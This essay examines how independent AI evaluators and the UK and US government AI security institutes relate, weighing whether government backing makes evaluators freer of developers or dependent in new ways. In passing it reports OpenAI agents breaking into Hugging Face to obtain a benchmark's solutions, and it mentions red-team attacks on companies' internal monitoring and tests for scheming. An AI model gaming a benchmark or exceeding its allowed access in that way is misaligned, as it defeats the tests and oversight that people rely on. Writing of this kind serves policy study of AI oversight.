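# Independent AI evaluators and government AI security institutes

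## Evaluators, government institutes and the ties between them

Independent AI evaluators test advanced AI models, or review how the companies behind them manage risk, and are part of neither those companies nor the government. Most are nonprofits, though some are businesses. Government institutes do similar testing. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both evaluators and institutes look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge. Both also depend on the few developers that train the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing a model before its public release (pre-deployment testing) requires the developer's permission unless a law compels access.

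Evaluators and governments have worked together since 2023. Governments have hired evaluators, funded them, borrowed their staff and written guidance for them.

### The evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. It began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. It now also studies whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the developers' models, in amounts it calls significant.

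Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals their makers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Apollo started out under a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that takes legal and financial responsibility for a younger project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investors and make profits but is legally committed to a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said it was making the change because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. It raised money from investors led by the firm 50Y to build a product arm, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. As a safeguard, Apollo designated two board seats for directors independent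 of the company and its funders, though one of these seats will exist only once the board has grown to six.

The rest of the field includes Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds software for understanding AI systems and investigates incidents. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that argues for safety audits of frontier developers. Its founder is Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). RAND, a large American nonprofit, evaluates models as a small part of its research programme. Scale AI, a for-profit company better known for supplying training data, also tests models.

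### From a taskforce to two institutes

The British government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. When its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department that housed it employed only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience.

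In September the body renamed itself the Frontier AI Taskforce. It said that "a neutral third party" had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It began by listing outside organisations that already knew how to do the work, and by 30 October there were eleven on the list (Hogarth, 2023, *Frontier AI Taskforce*).

| Partner | Announced | What it was to supply |
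|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | September 2023 | Assessment of risks just beyond the current frontier, ahead of the November summit on AI safety |
| Redwood Research, RAND | September 2023 | Help with the same risk assessment |
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Study of the risks where cybersecurity and frontier models meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Tests of social effects, with both co-founders joining on loan |
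| Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | Links to the wider scientific community |
| Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Research on how far AI systems can raise people's abilities in specialised fields |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Work on the possible loss of human control over AI systems |
| OpenMined | October 2023 | Technical infrastructure for safety research shared between governments and research organisations |

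The Frontier AI Taskforce used the word "partner" for quite different arrangements. Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific had contracts, according to the government announcement that appears in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment. The Taskforce said only that it would be "engaging" with Redwood and RAND. The partners were also not fully neutral. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex while at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a co-founder of ARC and a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The Taskforce had hardly anyone else to ask in 2023, because nearly everybody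 with experience of frontier models had gained it at a developer or with a developer's permission.

In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed 150 years of collective research experience, up from three in June, and announced that its work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute dates its founding to November 2023. It had begun pre-deployment testing by early 2024 and reported more than 30 technical researchers a few months later. In February 2025 it was renamed the AI Security Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to DSIT's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. It is therefore under ministers who answer to Parliament and lacks the protection of a separate legal existence.

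AISI calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes methods similar to those of the nonprofits. For cyber risks, its staff have built more than 80 automated tests of increasing difficulty, the hardest at roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert. Specialists then test the model by hand, because automated tests often miss the upper limit of what it can do. For criminal misuse, researchers give a range of models many rewordings of a harmful request, and another model grades each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Other teams cover dual-use science (work that could serve medicine or weapons), autonomous systems, societal resilience and the use of AI to manipulate people.

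CAISI is the American counterpart and, by AISI's description of itself, the smaller of the two. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in June 2025. Its place in a standards agency shapes its output. NIST (2026) describes draft best practices for automated benchmark tests, which CAISI released for public comment, and a commitment to "advocate for U.S. interests" in international talks on evaluation. Those talks take place through a network of state institutes from several countries. In July 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guidance, which AISI presents as support for third-party evaluators. The institutes therefore now help set the methods by which others will judge the nonprofits' work.

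### The kinds of tie

Seven arrangements connect evaluators with governments, and they differ in what passes between the two sides.

- A paid contract buys a defined service, and the customer writes the specification. METR has one with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models, to advise on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks.
- A grant supports work that the recipient proposes, within priorities the funder has set. Through the AISI Challenge Fund, DSIT (2025) offered researchers £50,000 to £200,000 per project.
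- A research agreement shares out work without a purchase. The American legal form is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under which a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but no money. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes a comparable division of labour with CAISI's predecessor: the government helps create the benchmarks, Scale runs the tests, and model builders decide whether the government sees the results.
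- Consortium membership gives an organisation a seat in a standing group that the government convenes. METR belongs to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium.
- In a joint test, two or more bodies examine the same models together. Singapore and the United Kingdom led one on AI agents in July 2025, though the participants in that exercise were state institutes, with no nonprofit among them as a member.
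- A secondment lends a person to the government while their own employer keeps them on its books, as the Collective Intelligence Project did with Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang in 2023. A guest researcher works in a government laboratory on similar terms without joining the civil service.
- Licensing makes the state an approver of testers. The usual model comes from finance, where the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies; Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. A private body that held such a licence would be an independent verification organisation, the subject of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

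One evaluator can have several of these ties at once. METR says it partners with AISI and lists it among its funders, in addition to the European contract and the American consortium. Three governments or groups of governments have some relationship with an organisation of a few dozen people. Whether that is worrying depends on what independence requires.

### What independence means

An evaluator is usually called independent if the developer neither owns it nor pays for its conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to that of an employee, takes roughly this position. The signatories want such evaluators to keep full editorial control and to refuse any payment that depends on their findings. They would also exclude organisations that a frontier company owns or governs,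 or that do other significant business with one. Apollo could fail this last condition if a frontier developer became a large customer for its monitoring tools. These specific restrictions all concern companies, and government funding of an evaluator is covered only by the letter's general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

A definition of independence that works for government institutes has to cover influence from anyone with leverage over the evaluator. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure for the test. The paper also requires that the evaluator be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep operating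 over time. In practice, an evaluator needs four things. It should be able to choose what it tests, which it cannot do if a developer offers one model and holds back another. It should be able to choose its methods, which a detailed contract specification can prevent. It should be free to publish its results, including those that embarrass a developer or a minister. And it needs continuity, because an organisation that expects to lose its access or funding soon has a reason to be cautious.

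The closest thing to a written standard is AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which the AI Evaluator Forum issued with a checklist in December 2025. The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) counts twelve members. AEF-1 has a small tie to government through its first-named author, Conrad Stosz, who is a former acting director of CAISI. According to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, he spoke at the launch.

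According to Adan and colleagues' summary, AEF-1 sets four kinds of conditions. The evaluator needs technical access, which means at least being able to send the model open-ended queries and ideally being able to see its internal workings. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must have analytic autonomy, meaning control over the evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results. It must also be open about how it did the work. Adan and colleagues compared eight evaluations by African teams with AEF-1 and found that none documented all of these conditions, though they noted that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

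Measured against the four powers, AEF-1 is strong on methods and fairly strong on scope and publication. It is weak on continuity because it assesses one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet every condition in March and have no access in June. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes the same gap, using the example of an evaluator who shades a report because he wants the developer to invite him back, and perhaps to hire him. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers; that the standard requires disclosure of a competitor's ownership without expressly barring a competitor's control; and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Better drafting could close most of these loopholes, but no checklist for a single evaluation can remove a developer's power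 to decline the next one. A government has similar power when it decides whether to renew a grant.

### Who designs the test, and who controls what it runs on

Adan (University of Oxford and the Centre for AI Security and Access) and colleagues clarify these dependencies by distinguishing design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and who writes up the findings. Infrastructure authority is control of the model access, computing power, data and money that the evaluation needs. Different organisations can hold the two.

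Their leading case is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which joined the July 2025 exercise on agents. Its staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and are credited as co-authors of the report. There is no record of them running a model. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own instruments. Kenya had gained some authority over design, but only over content. Others set the framework of metrics and scoring and held the infrastructure.

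Adan and colleagues sorted twelve African evaluation projects in this way and found that no team with design authority alone had more than partial independence. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African SAfriSenti project reached a high level. Sunbird AI paid for its computing with a foundation grant, while SAfriSenti used university hardware and some rented cloud capacity. The pattern rests on twelve cases, which are too few to establish a general rule. The researchers also acknowledge that part of the result follows from their definitions, because they treat the ability to run and repeat tests as a component of independence.

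One of their coding rules is also relevant to evaluators well beyond Africa. They count a philanthropic grant as infrastructure the evaluator holds, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count a provider's free credits as only partly held. Nobody has yet applied the scheme to METR or Apollo, and the researchers list evaluators in rich countries as future work. The rule suggests that METR would get a mixed result, because it designs its own tests and pays its staff from donations but gets the models, and much of the computing needed to run them, from the companies it examines.

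A government can alter that balance by paying for staff and lending computing power, and it may be able to get access to models that a nonprofit cannot. Its own position is not secure either. AISI's early access to models grew out of commitments that several companies made to the British government in June 2023, and the Taskforce then spent months negotiating to turn them into working access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", but people disagree about whether money, access or official standing from a state makes an evaluator more independent of the developers it tests or makes it dependent on the state.

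## The case that government backing frees evaluators from developers

People who want closer ties between evaluators and governments start from the developer's power to refuse the next test. Their argument has five premises:

1. An evaluator that relies on a developer for fees, access or goodwill has a reason to be lenient.
2. Public money and public contracts remove part of that reliance.
3. A state can ask for access that a small nonprofit cannot get, and can back the request with law.
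4. A state holds classified knowledge of weapons and cyber threats that evaluators need.
5. A public body gives findings a route to people who can act on them.

Different people make different parts of this case. The founders of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce stressed neutrality, model access and secret knowledge. In October 2023, Apollo Research asked the Taskforce for public funding and a formal role for technical advice in government. METR lists five submissions to US federal bodies between June 2023 and March 2025, on subjects from accountability policy to the misuse of models. Policy papers from 2026 added designs for laws and institutions.

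Only the premises about leniency and money directly concern independence from developers. The other three describe things a state has and a nonprofit lacks, which help an evaluator only if the state shares them.

### The reason to be lenient

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". It said that most testing of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and that nobody outside could verify the results. An outside evaluator does not fully solve this if it needs the company's cooperation. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's account of "structural capture", in which researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lead to them losing access, even though nobody censors them.

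METR has acknowledged that its early position was weak. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* asks readers not to treat its work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR's staff worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to report their findings outside the companies. They also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. The Decoder reported that the agents were looking for the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises and looked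 mostly at a single week of activity. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, protested that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit". METR's own statement is milder. It says that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report. The case provides good evidence that a developer can narrow an investigation, but little evidence that the investigators were lenient.

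Well-drafted contracts might deal with the problem without government help. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends writing the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on editorial control and payment into the agreement itself. Brundage and colleagues would add public registers of interests and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Advocates of government backing can reply that a contract covers one assessment, and the developer helps write it. *Embedded Assessments* acknowledges that developers may want to review findings in advance, and that overly restrictive terms could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns.

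Evaluators that depend on developers clearly have a motive to be lenient, but METR's record is some evidence that they don't always act on it. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and in October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both reports described new vulnerabilities. But outsiders see only the published reports. A better test would be to compare what dependent and independent evaluators say about the same model, or to count how often developers drop an evaluator after a harsh report.

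### Public money

In *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the evaluator Apollo Research asked the Taskforce to offer academics, nonprofits and companies grants for open-ended research and contracts for narrower questions, such as how to test a model's hacking abilities. Grants give evaluators more control over research design than contracts do. Apollo had an interest in the Taskforce's decision, since it joined the Taskforce's list of partners that same month.

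In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors, which could separate assessors from developers more thoroughly. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term research for government agencies that restrict their outside work. They therefore do not rely on developers' money and have no stake in how the government classifies a model.

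One objection is that evaluators may not be short of money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026 while refusing money from AI companies. AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, puts its funding at £66 million a year. METR still depends on developers for access to their models, and a grant cannot provide access to a model that its developer has not released. Supporters of public funding can answer that very few evaluators have donors on METR's scale. Apollo, for example, turned to private investors in 2026. Smaller evaluators could also use a state's computing power instead of a developer's free credits.

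The more worrying objection is that political influence may replace the developer's. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. The Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a financial conflict because he had invested in some of the companies concerned. He told the House of Lords, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that he and the department's most senior civil servant had gone through every investment he had made. He then gave up valuable holdings. Selling shares does not address the political conflict of a minister who would prefer a reassuring result, and the opposing view rests largely on that problem.

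Public money probably reduces reliance on developers for evaluators who would otherwise need fees from them, and does much less for those with rich donors. Evaluators' accounts could settle much of this by showing what share of their income and computing came from developers before and after a government began funding them. It would also help to know whether publicly funded evaluators turn down restrictive terms more often.

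### Access and the force of law

The Frontier AI Taskforce expected political weight to bring access to models. In June 2023, companies committed to giving what the Taskforce called "deep model access", and Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies agreed that November to deepen the access they gave before release. A nonprofit can ask for the same access, but it cannot have a prime minister announce the companies' response at a summit.

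Apollo wanted more than promises, and suggested that the Taskforce grow into a regulator in five steps: coordinating evaluators, funding them, advising ministers, carrying out reviews and inspections, and eventually licensing private actors. A week earlier, Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) had argued for enforcement on the grounds that careful companies need to know that careless ones will not overtake them. At least one developer, Anthropic, agreed with part of this. Its *Charting a path to AI accountability* called for mandatory external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to make a system misbehave) before advanced models are released, with NIST as one possible organiser.

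METR's submissions are more cautious about compulsion, but they support the same conclusion. *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported a Commerce Department plan to require developers to report on their largest models. METR wanted the rule to name specific dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. It also caught a drafting error. The rule referred to measures that "improve performance" on red-team tests, but a higher score on a test of bioweapons assistance means a more dangerous model. METR attached a list of suggested benchmarks, including its own measure of how long a task AI agents can complete.

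In its *Response to Request for Information* (2025) to the White House science office, METR suggested that developers notify the government of training runs above a set size, and that CAISI's predecessor review developers' risk plans and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). METR wrote that having "neutral third-parties" verify companies' claims would be beneficial if the stakes rose significantly. It presented most of these measures as preparation for future circumstances and said that none required an entirely new regulatory framework.

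These proposals fall short of the premise because a reporting rule gives information to the government, which helps outside evaluators only if the government passes it on. In its 2024 submission, METR asked the department for guidelines on sharing but did not ask it to let evaluators see the reports.

The premise is also weaker in practice, because governments have mostly asked developers to cooperate rather than compelled them. The British founding paper describes AISI as "not a regulator", makes information sharing voluntary and gives AISI no responsibility for release decisions. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a framework in which agencies ask participating developers for their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Even pointed official requests can fail. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released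 logs from the July incidents after he asked for them. A nonprofit with a good reputation can sometimes get more cooperation than a legislator. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all cooperated with METR on a study of what AI models could get away with inside those companies, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes.

Supporters of government backing reply that these failures show why the law has to change. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that legislators require companies to share the information verifiers need, and that verifiers be free to report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding data. Senator Blumenthal used the OpenAI case to argue for mandatory independent audits under his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to the Office of Representative Lieu, a bipartisan group of six House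 members proposed a similar measure, in which the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors. These proposals would close the gap in METR's submissions by giving access to evaluators as well as to the state.

A state could free evaluators from developers, but the American and British governments have so far only partly done so. The relevant evidence would show how much access institutes and nonprofits got to the same models, and what happened to developers who refused. Europe should eventually supply some of this evidence. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that the EU already has an AI Act and an incident reporting requirement, which OpenAI has used.

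### Classified knowledge

To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government concluded in its founding paper that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". Hogarth told the Lords that companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their own software without any connection to the experts inside states. The Taskforce's advisory board was a first attempt to connect the two, and included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

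METR accepts this premise for some risks. In its 2025 submission, it said that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and for cyber-offence, will likely overlap with classified information, and it named government offices that could lend NIST their expertise. Outsiders instead use tests such as WMDP-Bio, one of the biology benchmarks on METR's 2024 list, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions that measures "proxies" of hazardous knowledge. Senator Maria Cantwell went further than METR, saying that federal agencies, including the national laboratories, must take the lead in testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

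Classified knowledge matters less to evaluators that study autonomy or deception. In its submission, METR separates threats such as weapons and cyber-offence from capabilities that amplify risk, such as long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the subversion of human control. It asks for classified help only with the weapons and cyber tests. Apollo specialises in deceptive models, a subject that is also mostly unclassified.

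Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard for cyber capabilities and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. She proposes that the federally funded centres, which already have secure facilities, act as assessors while federal agencies keep the final decision. That would add a check, but it would give the work to established defence contractors rather than METR or Apollo. Secrecy can also limit an evaluator's freedom to publish. Apollo's own recommendations include a confidential process through which the Taskforce could "screen and halt the publication of strategically sensitive information".

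An institute could in principle measure the size of the benefit by running public proxy tests and classified tests on the same models and comparing the results. CAISI now has the opportunity to do this because its May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). If the two kinds of test ranked models in the same order, evaluators would lose little by working without classified information.

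### A route to people who can act

Apollo's most specific proposal was to give ministers a statutory duty, modelled on Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, to respond to the Taskforce's technical recommendations after an evaluation. The government would have to explain how it planned to follow the advice or why it rejected it. Ministers adopted a softer version a month later. AISI would share findings with policymakers, regulators and other countries, and could act as a "trusted intermediary" between companies that competition law and commercial secrecy keep from talking to each other.

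In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the think tank IAPS asked the US Commerce Department for a voluntary reporting channel open to company staff and third parties. An evaluator with a troubling result could then report it officially, provided its agreement with the developer allowed that.

However, nonprofits can reach politicians without an institute's help. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, and Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI cites METR's investigation directly. A government may also stop its institute from publishing. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Such an order would leave an evaluator that relied on CAISI to publicize its results without an audience.

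Supporters of a government role answer that outside evaluators protect against this. In May 2026 a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House to include independent research organisations in its oversight plans, as a guard against "overt politicization". MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that, after the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition asked the administration to investigate with the support of independent auditors. This model combines the state's authority to investigate with findings from evaluators that officials cannot easily suppress, so it works only if the evaluators keep the right to publish on their own.

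Evidence for the premise would have to link specific findings to specific decisions, such as a delayed release or a new safeguard, and compare the institutes' record with that of nonprofits. Hearings and letters show only that politicians are paying attention. The Next Web observed that by September 2026 Congress had discussed AI for three years without passing a federal law on it.

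## The case that government backing creates new dependencies

Sceptics of close ties between evaluators and governments mostly agree that developers have too much leverage over evaluators. They object that public backing gives governments leverage too, and may not reduce the leverage developers already have. They often call the danger capture, meaning that a watchdog comes to serve the interests of whoever it depends on. Control over budgets and hiring can be enough to cause capture, even without bribes or orders.

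The case comes from several writers, most of whom were concerned about companies. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, writes about technology firms and the academics who depend on them, but she compares the firms to the American military during the Cold War, which by her account shaped academic research and punished dissenters. *The steep cost of capture* (2025), a blog post about her essay, quotes her on the consequences of capture "whether military or industrial". If she is right, replacing a company's support with a government's changes who can apply pressure but does not remove it.

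Government backing could make an evaluator less independent in four ways. The evaluator may adapt its agenda to suit a large public customer. The government's interests may shape the evaluator's work. Developers may keep their leverage over the evaluator through the government institute. And people at all of these organizations may think so much alike that formal separation does little to make the evaluator independent.

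### One large customer

An evaluator is likely to adapt to a government customer that supplies much of its income, would be hard to replace, and wants different work from what the evaluator would choose. This can happen without any official interfering, because the evaluator hires people who can do the contracted work, and those people then suggest more of it.

The historian Stuart Leslie described something similar in American universities, where military institutions became closely involved in research after the Second World War. According to *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017), he traced how major laboratories at two universities grew with tens of millions of dollars in funding. He wrote that the challenges of the Cold War "defined what scientists and engineers studied", and that their methods changed too.

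Suppose an evaluator with twenty staff wins a ministry contract that pays for twelve of them to write tests of models' hacking ability. Its founders also want to study whether models sabotage the work of the people overseeing them, and the contract does not forbid this. But the evaluator fills its next few openings with security specialists to meet the contract's requirements, and nobody has time for the sabotage project. At renewal, its best record is in testing for hacking, so it bids for more of the same work. It still controls its methods and can publish what it likes, but it has lost much of its control over what it tests.

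A public specification can also be too narrow to do much good. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), give the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. Short grants create another problem, because an organisation that depends on them has to keep guessing what its funder will want next. All twelve of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on time-limited resources, and the researchers concluded that project funding can support a good evaluation but is poorly suited to sustaining an evaluator.

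One reply is that government-funded scientists have often told officials things they did not want to hear. *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war*, published in Physics Today, says that some of the projects in which civilian scientists advised the American government reshaped the country's defences, "sometimes against the wishes of the military". In 1960 the Defense Department began funding JASON, a select group of scientists, because it still needed objective technical advice. But the article also says that civilian scientists lost influence during the 1960s, partly because defence agencies had developed their own expertise. Evaluators could likewise lose influence over AISI as its technical staff grows.

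A better reply is that an evaluator can have several funders with opposed interests. A developer would usually like a mild report, while a charity that worries about catastrophe may expect a severe one. If the evaluator can survive losing either, it can risk annoying both. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, works somewhat like this. Uma Kalkar and colleagues describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* how it takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and how committees independent of both sponsors evaluate its projects. METR is in a fairly strong position because it has donations and ties to several governments. Redwood Research may be freer still. One of its members wrote in a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that being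 shut out by developers would be "by no means an existential threat".

Funders with opposing interests do not always cancel out each other's influence, though. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would assess OpenAI from the inside. An investor that competes with the company under assessment might welcome a harsh report, which would be a bias in the other direction. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, the example suggests that several funders help most when none is large and none has a stake in a particular finding. An evaluator that gets 80% of its money from one ministry gains little independence from five small donors.

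An evaluator can largely avoid this first kind of dependency only if it can raise enough money elsewhere. METR can, but many smaller organisations probably can't.

### The government's own interests

A government may want its own AI companies to succeed, its rivals to fall behind and some of its knowledge to stay secret. These aims distort an evaluator's work if it needs the approval of officials who hold them and those officials can influence which models it tests or which results are published.

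CAISI, which has a mandate to promote American interests in international talks on evaluation, has tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the model was competitive on the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had reported but did worse on a set of tests withheld from developers. CAISI needed no permission because DeepSeek had released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. An institute can therefore test an open Chinese model at any time, but it needs an invitation to test an unreleased American one. As a result, the public record could become more negative about Chinese models even if every official involved were fair.

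Secrecy could have a similar effect. Imagine that an institute hires an evaluator to test whether a Chinese model and an American one can help people attack power grids, and the evaluator finds them equally dangerous. The institute publishes the Chinese result to warn buyers. It sends the American result privately to the developer, which can fix the problem before attackers hear of it. Each decision is defensible and each report is accurate, but the public concludes that the Chinese model is more dangerous. The evaluator knows this is wrong, but its contract forbids it from saying so.

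Kalkar and colleagues worry about political and ideological influence. They suggest it may be wise to protect the body that approves evaluators from political shifts and from government limits on funding and salaries. They also want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks call for regulation, so that evaluators cannot turn their own preoccupations into policy. These two recommendations are in tension because the second gives politicians more influence over the agenda.

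Politicians may in turn take their agenda from developers. Kalkar and colleagues observe that American laws and bills on independent verification concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. Their most striking example is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. If such a definition became law, evaluators who followed it would also be adopting a developer's view of what matters. The system could then "appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms". This is a good argument about scope, though two of the paper's authors also have a stake in it, because they organise a programme for testing AI in everyday use, which a broader remit would favour.

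Governments also have reasons to want harsh results. They buy AI systems, and a defence ministry that plans to run a model on its own networks needs to know the model's faults. Apollo Research (2026) warns that poor access for testers could prevent proper vetting of models that governments buy for high-stakes uses. Officials can also limit their own discretion, as CAISI did when it committed to its held-out tests in advance. This makes it harder to choose tests that produce a convenient answer. But an institute that commits to its tests in advance can still withhold the results. To prevent the outcome in the power-grid example, it would also have to commit to publishing results for every model on the same terms.

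### Developers' leverage through the institute

A developer that can refuse to cooperate with an institute has leverage over it and over any evaluator that works through it. This holds only if the institute cannot compel access and wants to keep the access it has, and if the evaluator has no other way to reach the model. At least some of the institutes' access is voluntary. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that Microsoft signed agreements with both CAISI and AISI on 5 May 2026 to have its frontier models tested for risks to national security and public safety.

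METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how voluntary access can limit what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. A government institute has more political weight than METR, but it may also have to accept such terms while its access is voluntary.

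A developer can influence an evaluator's report without any formal relationship with the evaluator if the evaluator tests unreleased models only through an institute. For example, if the evaluator writes a harsh report about the developer, the developer might tell the institute, without ever contacting the evaluator, that it may have to shorten the testing period for its next model. An official who has spent a year negotiating that access might then ask the evaluator whether the report's summary could be "more balanced".

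Adan and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They distinguish a shortage of resources from a "control gap", in which people take part in an evaluation but have no authority over its priorities, methods, publication or continuation. More resources on the same terms do not close this gap. Adan and colleagues borrow the phrase "paradox of participation" from the researcher Marie-Therese Png, who used it for people whom governance initiatives formally include but shut out of decisions about resources and priorities. National wealth does not fully explain the gap, because Canada's role in state institutes' joint tests was close to Kenya's, though the published records do not show whether Canada chose that role. A nonprofit that only designed tasks for an institute to run would have the same gap.

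Defenders of government backing can reply that a developer risks more by refusing a state than by refusing a nonprofit, because ministers can complain publicly, buy from a competitor or propose a law. They can add that an evaluator that already depended on developers directly loses little by depending on them through an institute. On this view, voluntary access limits how much government backing can help, but the backing leaves evaluators no worse off.

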